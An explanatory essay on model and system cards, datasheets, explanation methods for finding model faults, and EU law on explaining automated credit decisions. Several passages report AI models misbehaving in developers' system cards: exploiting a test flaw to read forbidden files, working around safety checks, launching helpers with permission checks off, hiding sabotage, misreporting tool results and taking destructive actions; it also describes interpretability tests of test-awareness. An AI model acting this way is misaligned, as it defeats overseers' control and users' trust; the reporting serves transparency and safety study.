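Each added trait leaves fewer people in a group, so error rates for combinations of traits quickly become less precise. With 1,000 younger borrowers, the 13% figure is accurate to within about two points either way. If only 40 of them were also recent immigrants, and the model got five wrong, the true error rate for that group could be anywhere from roughly 5% to 26%. Mitchell and colleagues therefore ask for confidence intervals, which let readers see when a reassuring figure is based on very few people.

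### From the model to the whole system

A datasheet of the kind Gebru and colleagues proposed would add much that two lines about training data leave out, including why and how someone collected the loan records, what is missing and who maintains them. For loans from 2019 to 2022, the most useful entry might be about the pandemic, when many US lenders let borrowers pause payments and reported the accounts as up to date. A model trained on those records could learn to treat some borrowers in trouble as reliable, and a reviewer couldn't detect this from the model or its test results.

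IBM's FactSheets, which came out at about the same time as model cards, cover the system that contains the model. IBM based them on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a manufacturer's statement that a product meets certain standards. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared the two formats and found that only FactSheets include how the supplier will keep the system accurate after release. FactSheets also include the results of outside audits and ways to warn users about unsuitable inputs.

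In 2022 Meta published a system card about how Instagram ranks the posts in a user's feed, and in 2023 it published 22 cards for Facebook and Instagram. Many models contribute to one ranking, so even a perfect card for each model would not explain to a user why a particular post came first.

If the lender raises its pass mark from 620 to 660, it will refuse people it used to approve, even though the model gives them the same scores as before. A chatbot's behaviour depends even more on what surrounds the model. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on harmful requests and found that it handled them better with the safety instructions that the company's own chat site adds to each conversation. A business that builds on the model without those instructions gets a less careful product.

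### Inside a frontier system card

The longest system cards now come from companies that build frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, runs to more than 200 pages:

| Part | Pages | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 31 | Help with chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, risks from the model's own behaviour |
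| Cybersecurity | 14 | Ability to find and exploit software flaws, and the safeguards against misuse |
| Harmful requests | 18 | Refusals, child safety, mental health, political and social bias |
| Agents | 13 | Misuse when the model acts on a computer, and hidden instructions planted by attackers |
| Alignment | 49 | Dishonesty, evasion of oversight and other unwanted behaviour |
| Model welfare | 27 | The model's apparent preferences and distress |
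| Capabilities | 40 | Scores in coding, mathematics, science and office work |

Anthropic released version 5.2 that November. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed its card part by part in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which follows much the same outline. He found no meaningful change in the description of training.

Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests for the 5.1 card, but outsiders contributed some of the more demanding ones. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, examined how far the model could automate AI research. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied a design task on which it had already tested 57 people, so the model's score could be compared with theirs. One outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic reported the incident, though it rated the severity as low.

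Some results come from a different version of the model than the one on sale. For parts of the biological testing, the company used an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, because refusals would have made the model look less capable than it was. This is sensible for estimating the worst case, but a reader has to check which version produced each figure before applying it to the product.

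The card also contains Anthropic's own judgments, which outsiders may find hard to check. Mowshowitz agrees that version 5.2 falls short of Anthropic's second threshold for biological risk, but complains that outsiders can't tell what score would have crossed it. He disputes Anthropic's judgment on automated research. For version 5.1, Anthropic had reasoned partly that AI was not producing a sustained doubling of its pace of research. Days before Mowshowitz reviewed the 5.2 card, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate is close enough to a doubling, and uncertain enough, that it could support either judgment, and Anthropic makes the decision even though it has an interest in releasing the model.

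The card is long but gives little detail on some of the topics Mitchell and colleagues wanted covered. Anthropic describes the training data in less than a page, as "a proprietary mix" of public web pages, other datasets and text generated by other models. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about the earlier Fable 5, lists its size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Results by group also take up little space. Seven pages of the 5.1 card cover bias and election integrity, and about two compare performance across languages. This is partly excusable because a general chatbot has no fixed set of applicants to divide by age. A bank that wants to use it on loan applications will still have to break down the results by age itself.

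### The internal card and the published one

An organisation that relies on a model also needs records that it would rarely publish. The lender's two versions might differ like this:

| | Internal card | Published card |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The head of consumer credit, by name | The company and an email address |
| Approval | Who approved version 3.2, when, and on what conditions | Release date |
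| Open defects | Under-25 error rate of 13%, cause unknown, investigation due by June | "Accuracy may vary between groups" |
| Version history | Every change to the model, its data and the pass mark | Current version number |

The published entries are all true, but only the internal card names someone responsible for the 13% figure and sets a deadline, which lets a reviewer see whether the investigation is late. Companies have reasons to keep such details private. For example, attackers could exploit an open defect, and lawyers could quote the card's description of it. But many published cards omit even basic information. Puhlfürß and colleagues read ten and found only one with direct contact details for the developers.

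Frontier developers publish more than the lender in this example would. In its September card, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors. It also disclosed that, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, the model worked around safety checks or started helper programs with permission checks turned off. The card links to a redacted version of the company's latest risk report, so readers know that a fuller version exists but can't judge what the company removed.

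Some of these companies also publish a record of corrections. Two days after releasing the card for Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic corrected the product name on figures in three sections. OpenAI made a more substantial change six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, noting that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable everywhere. Copies downloaded before that change lack the expanded discussion.

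These logs record changes to the document. An internal history should also record changes to the model, which public documentation tends to be slow to reflect. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) write in *AI Transparency Atlas* that major updates to a model rarely lead to matching updates in its documentation.

### How complete published cards are

The largest audit looked at the platform Hugging Face in October 2022. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, found cards for 32,111 of its 74,970 models, or 43%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. The researchers then searched the cards for keywords to see which of the usual sections they contained:

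| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Only about one in 15 models, counting those without cards, had an evaluation section. Most of those sections gave a single result for the whole test set, which would hide the lender's 13%. Training sections were becoming more common, while the share of cards with limitations or evaluation sections was falling.

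The 100 most popular models had longer cards, averaging 521 words against 191 overall. A well-funded developer can afford both a better model and a better card, so this doesn't show that good cards attract users. Liang and colleagues tested whether they do by having one of their team, a Hugging Face employee, write detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. They compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards with those of 92 similar models that they left unchanged.

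Weekly downloads of the 16 models in one batch rose by 29% (margin of error 11% to 48%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models in the other batch rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group, so the cards apparently had no effect there. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This isn't very convincing, because the batches went up only a week apart, the holiday fell within three weeks of both, and it should also have affected the comparison group. The experiment is weak evidence that cards increase downloads, and it did not test whether people chose more suitable models.

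*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. By January 2026, 99.6% of them had cards, but only 75.2% had safety-specific fields and 21.2% had rules on acceptable use. Within this group, a model's popularity barely predicted how thoroughly its card covered safety and governance. The developer's identity was a much better predictor.

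The 75.2% figure probably makes the cards look better than they are. Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often contain only a general warning, such as "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone tested the model or what went wrong. They also found that developers rarely disclose in a standard way that they have trained a model on another model's output. A business that downloads such a model can't tell where its tendencies to refuse or comply came from, or whether a known fault in the older model has carried over.

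Mamirov and colleagues found a similar imbalance in 100 cards from Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and test metrics, while about 65% mentioned safety tests and 60% mentioned bias, often superficially. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. Anyone comparing two models therefore first has to work out which sections correspond.

These cards rarely cover explanations. Only about 20% of the cards that Mamirov and colleagues read dealt with interpretability. Puhlfürß and colleagues drew up 43 requirements from guidelines and documentation formats, two of which concern explanations: how and for whom the model produces them, and how the developer tested their quality. None of the ten cards they checked met either requirement. Earlier researchers had praised five of those cards, and the other five were for currently popular models,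 so the ten were probably better than average in some respects. However, the sample is small. If one card in five covered the subject, ten cards picked at random would all omit it about 11% of the time.

The lender's card has the same gap. It doesn't mention that the reasons in refusal letters come from Shapley values, who the reference applicant is, or how the lender groups its inputs, although each of these can change the reasons an applicant receives. Mitchell and colleagues suggest interpretation methods only as an optional extra, but the card for a model that produces refusal letters should include them as a standard section.

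The best-known company-level audit, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. The average was just under 41, and IBM scored highest with 95. Stanford (2025) describes three clusters of scores, at around 75, 35 and 15 points. The average was 58 a year earlier, but the fall is partly due to the researchers changing the criteria. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

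In the same month, Mamirov and colleagues put Meta among the companies that met about 80% of the researchers' own standard. Both results can be right because the Stanford index covers topics such as training data and economic impact, while Mamirov and colleagues give 45% of the marks to safety tests and severe risks. A company that quotes its transparency score should therefore also say who chose the criteria.

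### Late and missing cards

A card is most useful while customers are deciding whether to adopt a model, but large developers have sometimes published cards late or not at all. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, and took about three weeks to publish a card. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its card in August.

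OpenAI's reason makes some sense, since a model that can do nothing new probably poses few new catastrophic risks. But a business choosing a model also wants to know its error rates and weaknesses, which can change even if the model is no more powerful than the last one. Anthropic says it now publishes a system card with each release, and laws in California and the European Union require some disclosure for the largest models.

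Voluntary reporting to outsiders is patchier. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, researchers asked 23 companies to take part, but only seven prepared a report. The researchers had to write six more themselves.

### Cards drafted by language models

If developers skip writing a card even when it takes 40 minutes, an obvious remedy is to have a language model write it. Liu and colleagues built a tool to do this in 2024, and Mamirov and colleagues cite their work as evidence that the approach is feasible. The tool treats the card as a list of questions, finds relevant passages in the model's research paper and code repository, and has a language model answer from those passages. The researchers assessed the drafts for completeness, objectivity and faithfulness to the sources, and reported good results on all three. Human-written cards are a low standard for comparison, since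 many leave out the limitations altogether.

A tool like this can't report what nobody wrote down. If the lender's files contain only the 4% error rate, even a perfectly faithful draft will miss the 13%. A less faithful one might add that the model "performs consistently across age groups", because cards often contain sentences like that. This invented claim is worse than a blank section, which would at least prompt a reviewer to ask for the figures. The tool may also combine details from two versions of a model, especially when the sources don't make clear which version they describe.

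Scoring can make this worse. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models read whatever a web search found about each of 50 models and label every topic as detailed, mentioned or absent, then took the majority label. The paper describes a framework of 23 items, but its table lists 36. The labelling cost less than $3 in total, so regular checks on thousands of models would be affordable. However, "detailed" means only that specific information is present, whether or not it is true, so an invented error rate could earn full marks.

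Taking a majority vote helps less than it would if the three judges made errors independently, because they all read the same search results. If the search misses a document, all three will probably mark its contents as absent. If their errors were independent and each judge was wrong 10% of the time, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time.

A better test would start with cards that people have checked against the original records. The tool would draft each card again from those records, and a reviewer would count the draft's unsupported statements and the facts it missed. If a draft made 40 statements, 36 of them supported, and covered 30 of the 50 facts in the checked card, it would be 90% accurate but only 60% complete. The reviewer would also check whether the 20 missing facts included the serious defects.

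Some sections don't need a language model. Liang and colleagues found that 85% of the environmental impact sections on Hugging Face came from software that trained the model, tracked the emissions and filled in the card. A lender could set up its testing software to automatically add error rates by age group to every new version of the card.

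## How internal teams use explanations and cards to find faults

The lender's internal card lists one open defect: the model is wrong about 13% of borrowers under 25, compared with 3% of older ones, and nobody knows why. An analyst can look for the cause much as an engineer debugs other software. She guesses at a cause, looks for evidence, changes the suspected cause to see whether the result changes, then fixes the fault and records what she did. Explanations can supply some of the evidence, but she still has to test whether the suspected cause is the real one.

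### One fault from start to finish

Of the model's 130 errors on young borrowers, 110 are refusals of people who repaid. The analyst first suspects that the model deducts too many points for short credit histories. She calculates Shapley values for the 110 borrowers. On average, short history took the most points off their scores, with missed payments close behind, so her guess looks right.

She then gives each of the 110 the credit history of a typical older borrower, changes nothing else and runs the model again. Only 25 pass. A short credit history lowers the score of nearly every young borrower, including those the model classifies correctly, so its large Shapley value doesn't show that it causes the errors.

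Next she checks the missed payments against the original files and finds that one credit bureau reported paused student-loan payments as missed. When she corrects these entries, 70 of the 110 pass. So do 6 of the 60 young defaulters whom the model had rightly refused. The new error rate for the group is

(110 − 70 + 20 + 6) / 1,000 = 6.6%

where the 20 are defaulters the model was already approving.

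The Shapley values were faithful throughout, because the model did deduct points for missed payments. But no explanation of the model could have shown that the payments weren't missed. The lender now has to correct the training data, retrain the model and test it on loans the analyst hasn't used in her investigation. The card should then give the cause, the correction and the new error rate, which is still about twice that of older borrowers. Someone should also review the real applicants refused since version 3.2 came out, because some of their letters may have wrongly listed missed payments.

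### Engineers as the main audience

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with about 50 people from about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and most of them struggled to work out why their models performed badly. Among the organisations that had tried explanations, engineers used them most, followed by experts such as loan officers and content moderators. Of the eight uses the paper describes in detail, five were for engineers and none were for the people affected by the decisions.

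Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, and the interviews predate modern chatbots, so the proportions may be different now. The reasons for keeping explanations internal are still useful. Explanations often conflicted with what experts believed, sometimes because the model had picked up an accidental correlation. Engineers want to know about these conflicts, even though it would be awkward to describe them in a letter to a customer.

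One company in the study detected drivers' facial expressions from video. Its engineers used heatmaps to see why the model sometimes detected smiles that weren't there. They also found that a model meant to detect raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. To make its drowsiness detector easier to check, the company trained separate networks for signs such as closed eyes and yawns, and fed their outputs into a simple model. But the engineers could only study heatmaps one video at a time and had no useful way to combine them across 100 million frames, so they could miss a fault by looking at the wrong videos.

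Another company, which explained credit models, preferred Shapley values to LIME because LIME's explanations were often unexpected. This is understandable because LIME can be unstable, but an unexpected explanation may result from a fault in the model rather than a mistake by the tool, and the team has to run a test to find out which.

### Data scientists who trust the tools too much

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company look for problems in a model. The model predicted who earned more than $50,000 in US census data from 1994. Each participant had either SHAP or a readable model with a chart for every input. The researchers built six common problems into the exercise and asked a question about each:

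| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 used to predict current incomes | 10 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours sorted into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Too few wrong predictions to suggest improvements from | 8 of 11 |

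On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six faults, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. For one fault, the researchers had changed ages to 38 only for some high earners, so the predictions jumped at that age. One participant saw the jump and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools partly because they were publicly available and popular.

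The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important inputs looked the most important. This group had less confidence in the model than the others, but they were not significantly more likely to voice suspicions or less likely to call the model ready for use. About two thirds of all participants rated it favourably for deployment. People using the readable model read their charts more accurately than people using SHAP.

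The participants didn't know the data well and spent less than an hour on the survey. A team working on its own model should do better, but an independent reviewer at a bank may be in much the same position as these participants.

### The model that learned that asthma lowers risk

The best-known case of a fault found by reading a model comes from a medical project in the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

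The project also tested a program that learned readable rules. One was that pneumonia patients with asthma were *less* likely to die than those without it. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked very well. But a model that relied on the pattern would have recommended sending these patients home, and they were at much higher risk without intensive care.

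The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. It could have repaired them, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but it decided not to use them because it couldn't tell what else they had learned. If pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, for instance, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which also had the asthma fault, but the team could correct it by changing one number.

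About 20 years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a more flexible readable model:

g(risk) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here g puts the risk on a scale where effects add up, and β₀ is a starting value. Each fⱼ is a curve for one input, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of inputs. A doctor can view all 56 of them as charts. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and a random forest (0.846).

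One of the charts showed the asthma fault again. The model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering risk, probably because those patients also got earlier or more intensive care. The chart for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The researchers checked and found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range, because the data stored normal heart rates as zero.

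An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the asthma fault. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so the rule made the predictions more accurate, though probably only slightly. Someone had to know how hospitals treat asthmatics to see the danger. The repair also needs medical judgment. Doctors can remove the asthma effect or redraw it as an added risk, but the data include too few asthmatics who went without intensive treatment to show how large that risk should be.

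Whether the rule is a fault depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unrepaired model good for health insurers, but not for decisions about treatment. An insurer wants to predict what will happen to patients who receive the usual care, whereas a doctor is deciding what care to give. A model card that stated only the accuracy would look equally good to both, so the intended use section matters a great deal.

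### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

The researchers suspected that the network was recognising which hospital each X-ray came from. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1% of those from NIH. A rule that ignored the image and ranked Mount Sinai patients as higher risk had an AUC of 0.861.

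Researchers studying a network that detects pneumonia trained a second network to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken. The second network was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from two hospital systems, and its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. This showed that a network could recognise the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network did so.

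To test the suspected cause directly, Zech and colleagues built training sets that were the same size and had the same overall pneumonia rate, 5%, but split the cases differently between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network did better on X-rays from hospitals it had trained on and worse on those from Indiana. Covering up the metal token would not have solved this, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify where it came from.

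The same fault turned up in models for detecting COVID-19. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way as several recently published ones. The X-rays of COVID patients came from an online collection taken largely from scientific publications, and those of other patients came from NIH. On X-rays from elsewhere, the networks lost half their predictive performance.

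DeGrave and colleagues first checked other possible causes. Simpler models had the same problem, and so did the original models when the researchers counted only X-rays in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID. They then made heatmaps, which highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the left and right markers, arrows and image edges. When they swapped the markers between a COVID image and a non-COVID image, the marker more common in COVID images raised the predicted odds of the disease, and the other lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect, so editing the image didn't explain the result on its own.

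To fix this, they recommend collecting and processing all the X-rays the same way, and training models to estimate how severe the visible signs are. They also warn that a test at another hospital can miss this kind of fault. If men were more likely to have COVID at both hospitals, a network that recognised a patient's sex would do well at both without detecting the disease.

Cleaning up the images afterwards may not remove every clue to where they came from. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, researchers removed large age differences and traces of image processing, and cropped the X-rays to the lungs, but their networks still detected such clues.

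### Faults that nobody suspects

In the X-ray studies, the researchers already had a reason to suspect the hospital before they looked at a heatmap. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations also help when nobody knows what to look for. They planted shortcuts in training images, for example by pasting a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They then measured how strongly each model relied on the shortcut:

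score = P(the model picks the planted class after the tag is added)

They calculated this score on images that lacked the tag and that the model had originally put in another class. They counted a model as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every shortcut and class.

In images with the tag, the heatmaps usually highlighted it. They were much less useful for a blurred background, which has no obvious shape to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that heatmaps gave no reliable sign of the fault on images without the tag. Their figures are less clear-cut than that conclusion, because three of the four heatmap methods gave noticeably different results for faulty and sound models. But an engineer normally has only one model, so she can't make that comparison.

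Heatmaps also highlighted the tag in models that ignored it. An engineer could therefore spend days trying to fix a fault that doesn't exist. She could avoid this by adding the tag to some images and seeing that the predictions stay the same.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned some people about possible shortcuts. The median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), were:

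| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people a little more wary of the faulty model, but not enough to reject it. The influential training images made them just as wary of the sound model. People rejected the faulty model only when they had both a warning and concept scores. These scores measure how much a prediction depends on a concept the engineer chooses, such as "tag", so she has to suspect the tag already to use them.

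*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS) (2022)* argues, more optimistically, that some post hoc explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this. A reviewer still has to recognise the shortcut. Readable models have an advantage here because she can go through every pattern they use, as with the 56 pneumonia charts. Kaur and colleagues' participants show that she may still accept a strange pattern.

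### What a card adds

A good card or datasheet can give engineers reason to suspect a fault. If the records for the COVID images had stated that all the positive cases came from one source and all the negative ones from another, a reviewer could have predicted the fault before anyone trained a model. DeGrave and colleagues want developers to routinely report such details about patients, hospitals and image processing.

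These records should also include the equipment used to collect the data. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. A network could tell the departments apart perfectly, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. Zech and colleagues learned about the scanners only after looking through images by hand.

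Cards also help a team compare versions, if the test stays the same. Anthropic lowered one of Claude Opus 4.6's web-search scores from 83.97% to 83.73% a month after release, because a better detector had found three more answers that the model reached in unintended ways. The change is tiny, but an older model scored without the new detector would have a slight unfair advantage. The lender has the same problem if it tests version 3.2 on one set of loans and version 3.3 on another. It should run both versions on the same loans and put both results on the card.

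When a model passes from one team to another, the receiving team often relies on conversation as well as the card. Winecoff and Bogen report that many practitioners only skim the documentation before arranging a meeting. This is sensible if the document helps them ask better questions. But a bank that licenses a model from another company may have nobody to ask, and the developer may never have considered the bank's use.

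### Why internal documents go stale or unread

Documentation often benefits people other than those who write it. According to Winecoff and Bogen, companies rarely reward good documentation unless a regulation or a client requires it, and staff consider it less important for promotion than building products. When short of time, staff leave questions blank or copy text from another system's documentation. They also tend to record what they need themselves and leave out what a newcomer would need.

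Delay makes this worse because developers forget why they dropped certain data or chose a particular test, and reconstructing their reasons later is slow and error-prone. Some writers also simplify or leave out details that they expect to confuse colleagues and cause arguments. The lender's analyst should therefore record the student-loan error on the day she finds it, including her mistaken first guess, so that the next person doesn't spend a week on credit histories.

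Even good documentation may not lead to action. Winecoff and Bogen describe an experiment in which 23 practitioners examined a dataset, some with documentation and some without. Those with documentation were more likely to notice ethical problems unprompted, but both groups had difficulty planning how to deal with them.

One remedy is to require the document before release. Bhatt and colleagues found a similar practice at financial companies, where risk and legal teams had to review each model before use. Data scientists there saw explanations as a way to check whether a model behaved sensibly, for instance that a small change in an input didn't cause a large jump in the output.

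Anthropic also uses written reports to make release decisions. For Opus 4.6, specialist teams reported on the model's dangerous capabilities, a separate team criticised their findings, and the chief executive and another senior official made the decision. The process still relied heavily on judgment. In automated AI research, the model had roughly reached the limits that Anthropic's benchmark tasks were meant to check, so the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of its employees.

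It is hard to say how much these requirements improve the documents or the models. Winecoff and Bogen acknowledge little direct evidence that documentation improves governance, and only eight of the 37 methods they reviewed came with any empirical evidence. They also worry that people who write mainly to comply will overlook problems that no policy mentions. A release requirement should at least ensure that a card exists, but a reviewer who doesn't compare the card with the test records could easily approve one copied from another model.

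### Looking inside a language model before release

Developers of large language models now use similar methods to investigate strange behaviour. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic used several tools that examine the model's internal numbers. One of them, a sparse autoencoder, breaks these numbers down into features that people can often label, such as "deception". The case studies covered behaviours such as misreporting the results of software tools and unexpectedly switching languages.

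The company also wanted to know whether the model behaved differently when it recognised a test. Its researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with being tested, then repeated tests for deception and other misbehaviour. If the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, suppressing that recognition should make its behaviour worse.

Two months later, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, describes features with labels such as "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". The researchers identified patterns for different emotions by comparing the model's internal numbers on stories whose characters felt those emotions. They then strengthened these patterns while the model worked, a technique called steering. Destructive actions became more common when they strengthened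 positive emotions and less common when they strengthened negative ones.

This example shows why a label isn't enough. An engineer who noticed a pattern for guilt or fear during a destructive action might well have blamed it, but the steering results suggest that patterns for negative emotions tend to make the model less likely to act destructively. The results show only that these patterns affect what the model does, not that it feels anything.

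Finding an internal cause has not yet solved the problem. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and the company again examined the model's internals to investigate. Overall, Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview on alignment tests.

The findings also don't necessarily change a release. Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessor at hiding sabotage and sometimes took risky actions on a computer without asking, but Anthropic judged neither serious enough to affect the release. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic did raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recently disclosed incidents during cybersecurity tests.

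## What the law requires people to be told about automated decisions

Companies mostly decide for themselves what to put in a system card, but the law often sets out what a lender must tell an applicant it turns down. European law requires an account of how the system used the applicant's data, and US credit law requires the main reasons for the refusal. From 1 January 2027, Colorado and California will add duties that also cover other automated decisions, such as hiring.

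### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation gives the example of the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision.

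If a person subject to an automated decision asks, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR requires the organisation to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to explain the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The organisation normally has a month to reply. Articles 13 and 14 require it to provide similar information without a request.

These requirements apply only when someone has made an automated decision, which left a gap in lending. A credit agency calculates a score but doesn't refuse anyone a loan, and the bank that does often doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. An applicant could therefore ask both for an explanation and not get one.

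The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract.

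Whether the agency must explain the score therefore depends on how the lender uses it. If the lender automatically refuses everyone below 620, the agency has to explain the score because it determines the outcome. If a loan officer considers the score alongside payslips and regularly overrules it, the agency probably has no such duty. The Court did not specify how often the officer would have to disagree. If the officer signs every refusal but almost never departs from the score, the agency would probably still have to explain the score.

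### The refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what the explanation has to contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically and rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that because of trade secrecy it owed her nothing beyond what it had already sent. It had told her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, a federal court ruled that this did not let her understand how the company had reached the score. The ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet sent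 her nothing more. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused, saying the company had already done enough.

She took the city to court, and the court appointed an expert to work out what a proper answer would contain. The expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the data about CK used for each factor (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

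The Vienna court also found signs that the explanation was false. The information Dun & Bradstreet had given CK, including the score, showed very good credit standing, but the profile behind the refusal had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR entitles people to verify what a company tells them, since otherwise any company could send incorrect information.

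### What CK was entitled to

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. Its main argument was that people can't effectively use their Article 22 right to contest an automated decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

A company can't meet this duty by sending a formula or describing every step in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It also can't use its system's complexity as a reason not to explain. The Court suggested that for profiling like CK's, it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is essentially the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, but the Court left the Vienna court to decide whether such an explanation would be enough in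 this case.

The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, so a clear and plausible account of a different procedure isn't enough. The Court applied this to the contradiction in CK's case. If she had never received the real profile, she could get it through her ordinary right of access to her data. Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain why that profile differed from the one it had described to her.

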